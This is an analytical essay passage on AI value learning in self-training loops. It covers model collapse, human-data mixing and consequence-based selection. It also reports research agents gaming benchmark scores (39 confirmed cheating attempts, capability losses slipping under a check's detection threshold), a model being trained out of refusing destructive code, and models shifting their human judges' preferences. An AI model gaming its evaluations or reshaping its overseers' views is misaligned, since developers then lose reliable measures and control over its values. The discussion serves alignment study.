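Developers can also add human-written text to every round of training without changing how answers are judged. In the example of the two answers about the friend, asking starts with 37.5% of their combined probability. Suppose 60% of the relevant human text recommends asking, and the rest of each round's training text comes from the loop that squares the model's own probabilities. If half of the text is human, asking settles at 75%, whatever the starting model preferred. If only a tenth is human, the less likely answer keeps some probability, but the starting model still determines which answer dominates. Asking then falls to about 6%, whereas it would rise to 96% if the model had started at 55%.

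How much human text a real loop needs depends on what happens to the old data. Most early studies of model collapse replaced the training set each round with the latest model's output. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared this with keeping the original data and all later outputs. In each round, they trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters from scratch on simple children's stories. The error on test stories rose with every round when new stories replaced old ones, but stayed level or fell when stories accumulated.

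They also proved a version of this for linear regression. If c is the first model's error, the error after n rounds is

with replacement: c · n

with accumulation: c · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²), which never exceeds 1.65 · c

After ten rounds, the error is 10c if each round's outputs replace the earlier data, and 1.55c if they are added to it. When outputs are added, those from round i make up 1/i of the data at that point, so their random error has less effect each round. Keeping the original data matters as well as the quantity. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues used equally large training sets made entirely of the latest model's output, performance still declined, though more slowly.

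Images of faces were a partial exception, because accumulating data slowed the decline but did not stop it. The generator kept broad features such as gender but lost details such as glasses. A loop that trains on moral advice might similarly keep the main positions but lose the qualifications people attach to them.

Two features of this study limit how far its result applies to learning values. The "real" stories came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the outside reference was again text by other models, as in the SPIN experiment. The study also used samples from each model without a judge to choose between them, and Gerstgrasser and colleagues left filtering by people to future work. A limit on random error doesn't limit the error from a reward that pushes in the same direction every time, especially as the original text shrinks to a twentieth of the data after twenty rounds.

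Later papers reach different conclusions about how much synthetic training data is safe. *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) found that models kept their performance over one to three rounds when 10% to 20% of the data was synthetic. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) concludes that the safe share depends on the task. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from generalising better as training continues. These findings may be compatible because they measure different things, and a model can stop improving without getting worse. Getting worse matters more for value learning, but none of these proportions comes from an experiment that tracked values.

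Collecting the right human data can be expensive, particularly for rare views. Wei and colleagues, whose model of changing tastes was described earlier, worked out how to choose it economically. In their test, frogs, horses, ships and trucks each had to make up at least 8% of an image generator's output, although simulated users initially preferred aeroplanes. A real picture of an aeroplane cost 1 unit, and one of a frog cost 30.

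| Real data in each round | Cost per round | Share of the four protected types |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50%, all types equally | 41,000 | 5.9% to 7.7% |
| 80%, all types equally | 65,600 | 9.7% to 11.3% |
| 33%, chosen by the algorithm | 44,043 | 8.4% to 11.3% |

The chosen mixture met the target at a third less cost than the 80% mixture. This was a single run with pictures, but the approach should carry over to text. Accounts by patients who were glad that nobody asked them may be as rare as the frog pictures, and developers could pay for those accounts specifically. Someone would still have to decide which views deserve protection and at what share, because the algorithm takes that decision as an input.

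### Letting consequences decide

Some researchers want to do without human verdicts and let the world select what a model learns. Dodgson, Alhajir and colleagues (2026), in *Survival is the Only Reward*, gave a small language model access to a network of simulated computers. The loop ran like this:

1. The model explores the system and lists strategies for freeing storage space.
2. It writes code for one of them, and the system runs the code.
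3. The program measures how much usable storage the model gained or lost.
4. It keeps the records of attempts that gained space and discards the rest.
5. After about 4,500 rows of such records, the original model trains on them, and the improved version continues.

Dodgson and colleagues ran three lines of models for thirteen versions each. The lines differed in which earlier records they trained on. The table shows the share of available space each line freed, averaged over three separate test runs.

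| Records used for training | First version | Best version | Last version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All earlier rounds | 3.1% | 17.1% | 16.6% |
| The three most recent rounds | 3.4% | 11.3% | 9.0% |
| The three best-performing rounds | 4.3% | 11.6% | 5.7% |

The line that trained on its best rounds collapsed in the last two versions. Dodgson and colleagues think its training data combined incompatible strategies that had worked in different circumstances. The results varied a lot between test runs, so the ranking of the three lines is less certain than their initial improvement.

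The amount of free disk space is a real outside check, because arguing about storage doesn't free any. Dodgson and colleagues claim that the set-up also makes proxy optimisation impossible, which seems right only if storage is what people want. People also supplied more than the abstract suggests. They instructed the model to find and free up space, and in every round they added 500 rows of questions and answers from the website Stack Exchange.

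A footnote is more revealing about human values. The model initially tended to refuse to write potentially destructive code, and the team deliberately included tasks that required such code, partly to see how long the model would take to unlearn this reluctance. The environment rewarded space, not caution. A service that advised dying patients' families and kept whatever made them renew their subscriptions would be tied to consequences in the same way. It would learn to give comforting advice if that sold better than honest advice.

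The writer Gwern, in the essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, explains more carefully what such tests are good for. He describes many systems as two nested loops. The outer loop is slow and wasteful but uses the outcome that ultimately matters, such as bankruptcy or death. The inner loop learns quickly from richer signals that may be misleading. For example, a company can use its number of daily users to guide decisions for years, but eventually it has to make a profit. Bankruptcy provides only about one bit of information about billions of decisions, so a company can learn little from it, but it is useful because it eliminates companies whose internal measures have gone wrong.

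His example from AI is a set of 30 DeepMind agents that learned to play capture the flag in teams. Each agent learned mostly from the points it earned within a match for flags and attacks. An agent could collect many points and still lose, so after each set of matches a second process ranked the agents only by wins and replaced weak ones with altered copies of better ones. The alterations could change an agent's scheme for valuing points, so selecting for wins corrected those schemes over time.

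Developers could build a value-learning loop on this pattern. Several judges that are inexpensive to run, each with its own rubric, would train several versions of a model. Every few months, bereaved families would say whether the advice they had received was good, and developers would replace the judges whose models did worst. Collecting these ratings would be slow, because by the usual statistical standards it takes nearly 400 families per judge to distinguish 60% approval of the advice from 50%. Families can also misjudge what happened to them.

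Gwern's discussion of culture suggests how such a test can fail. He argues that farming traditions are often sensible because harvests give regular feedback, but that most traditional medicine doesn't work, because patients recover or die for many reasons and a bad remedy rarely destroys a society. Moral advice is more like medicine than farming, because a family that regrets its silence will seldom know what would have happened if it had spoken.

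### A loop with outside tests

Where people have already built good tests, a loop can go a long way with little further help. Chen and colleagues' study is the clearest example. In 2026, they had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 do alignment research on small open models. The agents tackled ten failures separately, including sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong), deception and social bias. Five agents worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a training method, ran it for about 30 minutes and received a score from a separate program. For each benchmark, the score was

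(new result − original result) / (perfect result − original result)

and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean over three to five benchmarks. This kind of average punishes neglect. Closing 90% of the gap on one of two benchmarks and 10% on the other scores 30%, while 50% on both scores 50%.

The loop was largely self-training, since 74% of the 1,601 methods trained the small model on text it had written. But the scores came from outside the loop, and the agents never saw the test questions. Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. For each failure, they also helped on a further benchmark that the agents didn't know about. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap. Proposals by experienced researchers closed 20%, but the researchers could not test and improve their ideas as the agents could.

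The results depended largely on how the tests were designed. When the agents optimised a single benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to others. A monitor confirmed cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, none of which became a reported result. The agents most often cheated by running the same method again in the hope of a lucky score. The methods also weakened abilities that the score covered only loosely. For each of the ten failures, the best method reduced the ability to follow precise instructions, and for five of them the drop was 9.5 to 12 points. The methods still passed because the check on general abilities could reliably detect only drops of roughly 11 to 13 points.

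In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, and with about 2,400 examples, the loop closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. The loop optimised for results on an automated audit, and Chen and colleagues reported results from the same kind of audit, so the comparison with the released model is weaker evidence than the results on hidden benchmarks.

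None of this extends to values that nobody has measured. Chen and colleagues say that without benchmarks the agents "have nothing to hill-climb against", and Anthropic notes that the study didn't measure political bias. They have in mind new or rare failures, for which someone could build a benchmark later. With a contested moral question, the obstacle is that people disagree about the right answer. Each benchmark in the study defines a perfect score, and most people accept that a model shouldn't state what it knows to be false. A benchmark for advice about the dying friend would have to define a perfect score for choosing between telling, asking and staying silent, so its designers would have to settle the dispute before the agents began. Combining a test of honesty with a test of kindness would still settle it, because the averaging formula treats the two as equally important.

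### What people's choices leave open

Every method so far assumes that human judgement, once collected, reveals what people value. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that behaviour alone cannot do this. What someone does depends both on what she wants and on how she turns wants into actions, and an observer sees only the result. Suppose the dying friend's sister says nothing to him. Two explanations fit equally well:

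- She wants to spare him, and she does what she wants.
- She wants him to know, and she does the opposite of what she wants.

More observations don't help, because the second explanation can match the first in every situation. Preferring simple explanations doesn't help either. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that some absurd explanations are about as simple as any that fit the behaviour. The second explanation, for example, only reverses both parts of the first. An observer therefore has to add assumptions about how people's choices relate to their values, and can't get those assumptions from the choices themselves.

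Nobody would seriously believe the second explanation of the sister's silence, but less extreme versions of the problem come up whenever developers train on human comparisons. If labellers keep picking the longer answer, they may value detail, or they may be using length as a shortcut. A reward model can fit their choices perfectly in either case, but the two cases call for different training. The Bradley-Terry model simply treats the more frequent choice as the more valued one. Asking labellers for their reasons usually helps, but only if they report them accurately. Developers who collect fresh verdicts in every round still have to assume how those verdicts relate to what labellers value.

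Disagreement adds a second problem. In the illustration with a moving reference, the outcome depended on whether more or less than 62.5% of the panel preferred asking. If exactly 62.5% of the population prefers asking, about half of all random panels of 100 people will fall on each side, and two companies that follow the same careful procedure could end up with opposite models. Larger panels reduce the role of chance, but companies still have to decide whom to include, and patients, relatives and nurses may each have a stable majority for a different answer. A loop that preserves disagreement, as one with a fixed reference partly does, avoids turning a narrow majority into a model that always gives the same answer, but it also preserves disagreements that one side ought to win.

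### When the model changes its judges

The judges' values may also change during training, and the model may cause the change. As an earlier section described, AI systems can already out-argue skilled human persuaders, but they can also influence people without arguing. Wei and colleagues cite studies in which AI assistance changed the tone, vocabulary and meaning of what people wrote and made their creative work more alike.

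A model can cancel an outside bonus even if it influences its judges slowly. Suppose 65% of a panel prefer asking at first, which would be enough to reverse the outcome if their views stayed the same. Between rounds, the panel reads the model's answers, most of which favour telling, and support for asking drops by three percentage points each time. L rises from −0.51 to −0.27 over three rounds, so the human verdicts appear to be working. But by then support has fallen to 56%, too little to continue the recovery, and telling eventually wins. The records would show that people judged the model in every round and that it increasingly gave them what they preferred.

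Adding outside data also helps when preferences change, but the limit on generated data is stricter. With the settings of Wei and colleagues' main experiment, their worst-case limit on the generated share of the data is about one eleventh of the limit for fixed preferences.

Text written before people used these systems is free of their influence, but it leaves out what people have learned since. Today's verdicts may reflect both learning and influence. Developers could partly separate the two by giving a random half of a panel access to the model some months before the other half, then comparing the two groups' verdicts before the second group gets access. If 65% of those without access preferred asking and 50% of those with access did, access to the model would have lowered the share by roughly 15 points. Some of those people may have changed their minds for good reasons, and the comparison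 wouldn't show how many. It would also get harder to run every year, as more people will have already taken advice from a similar model.
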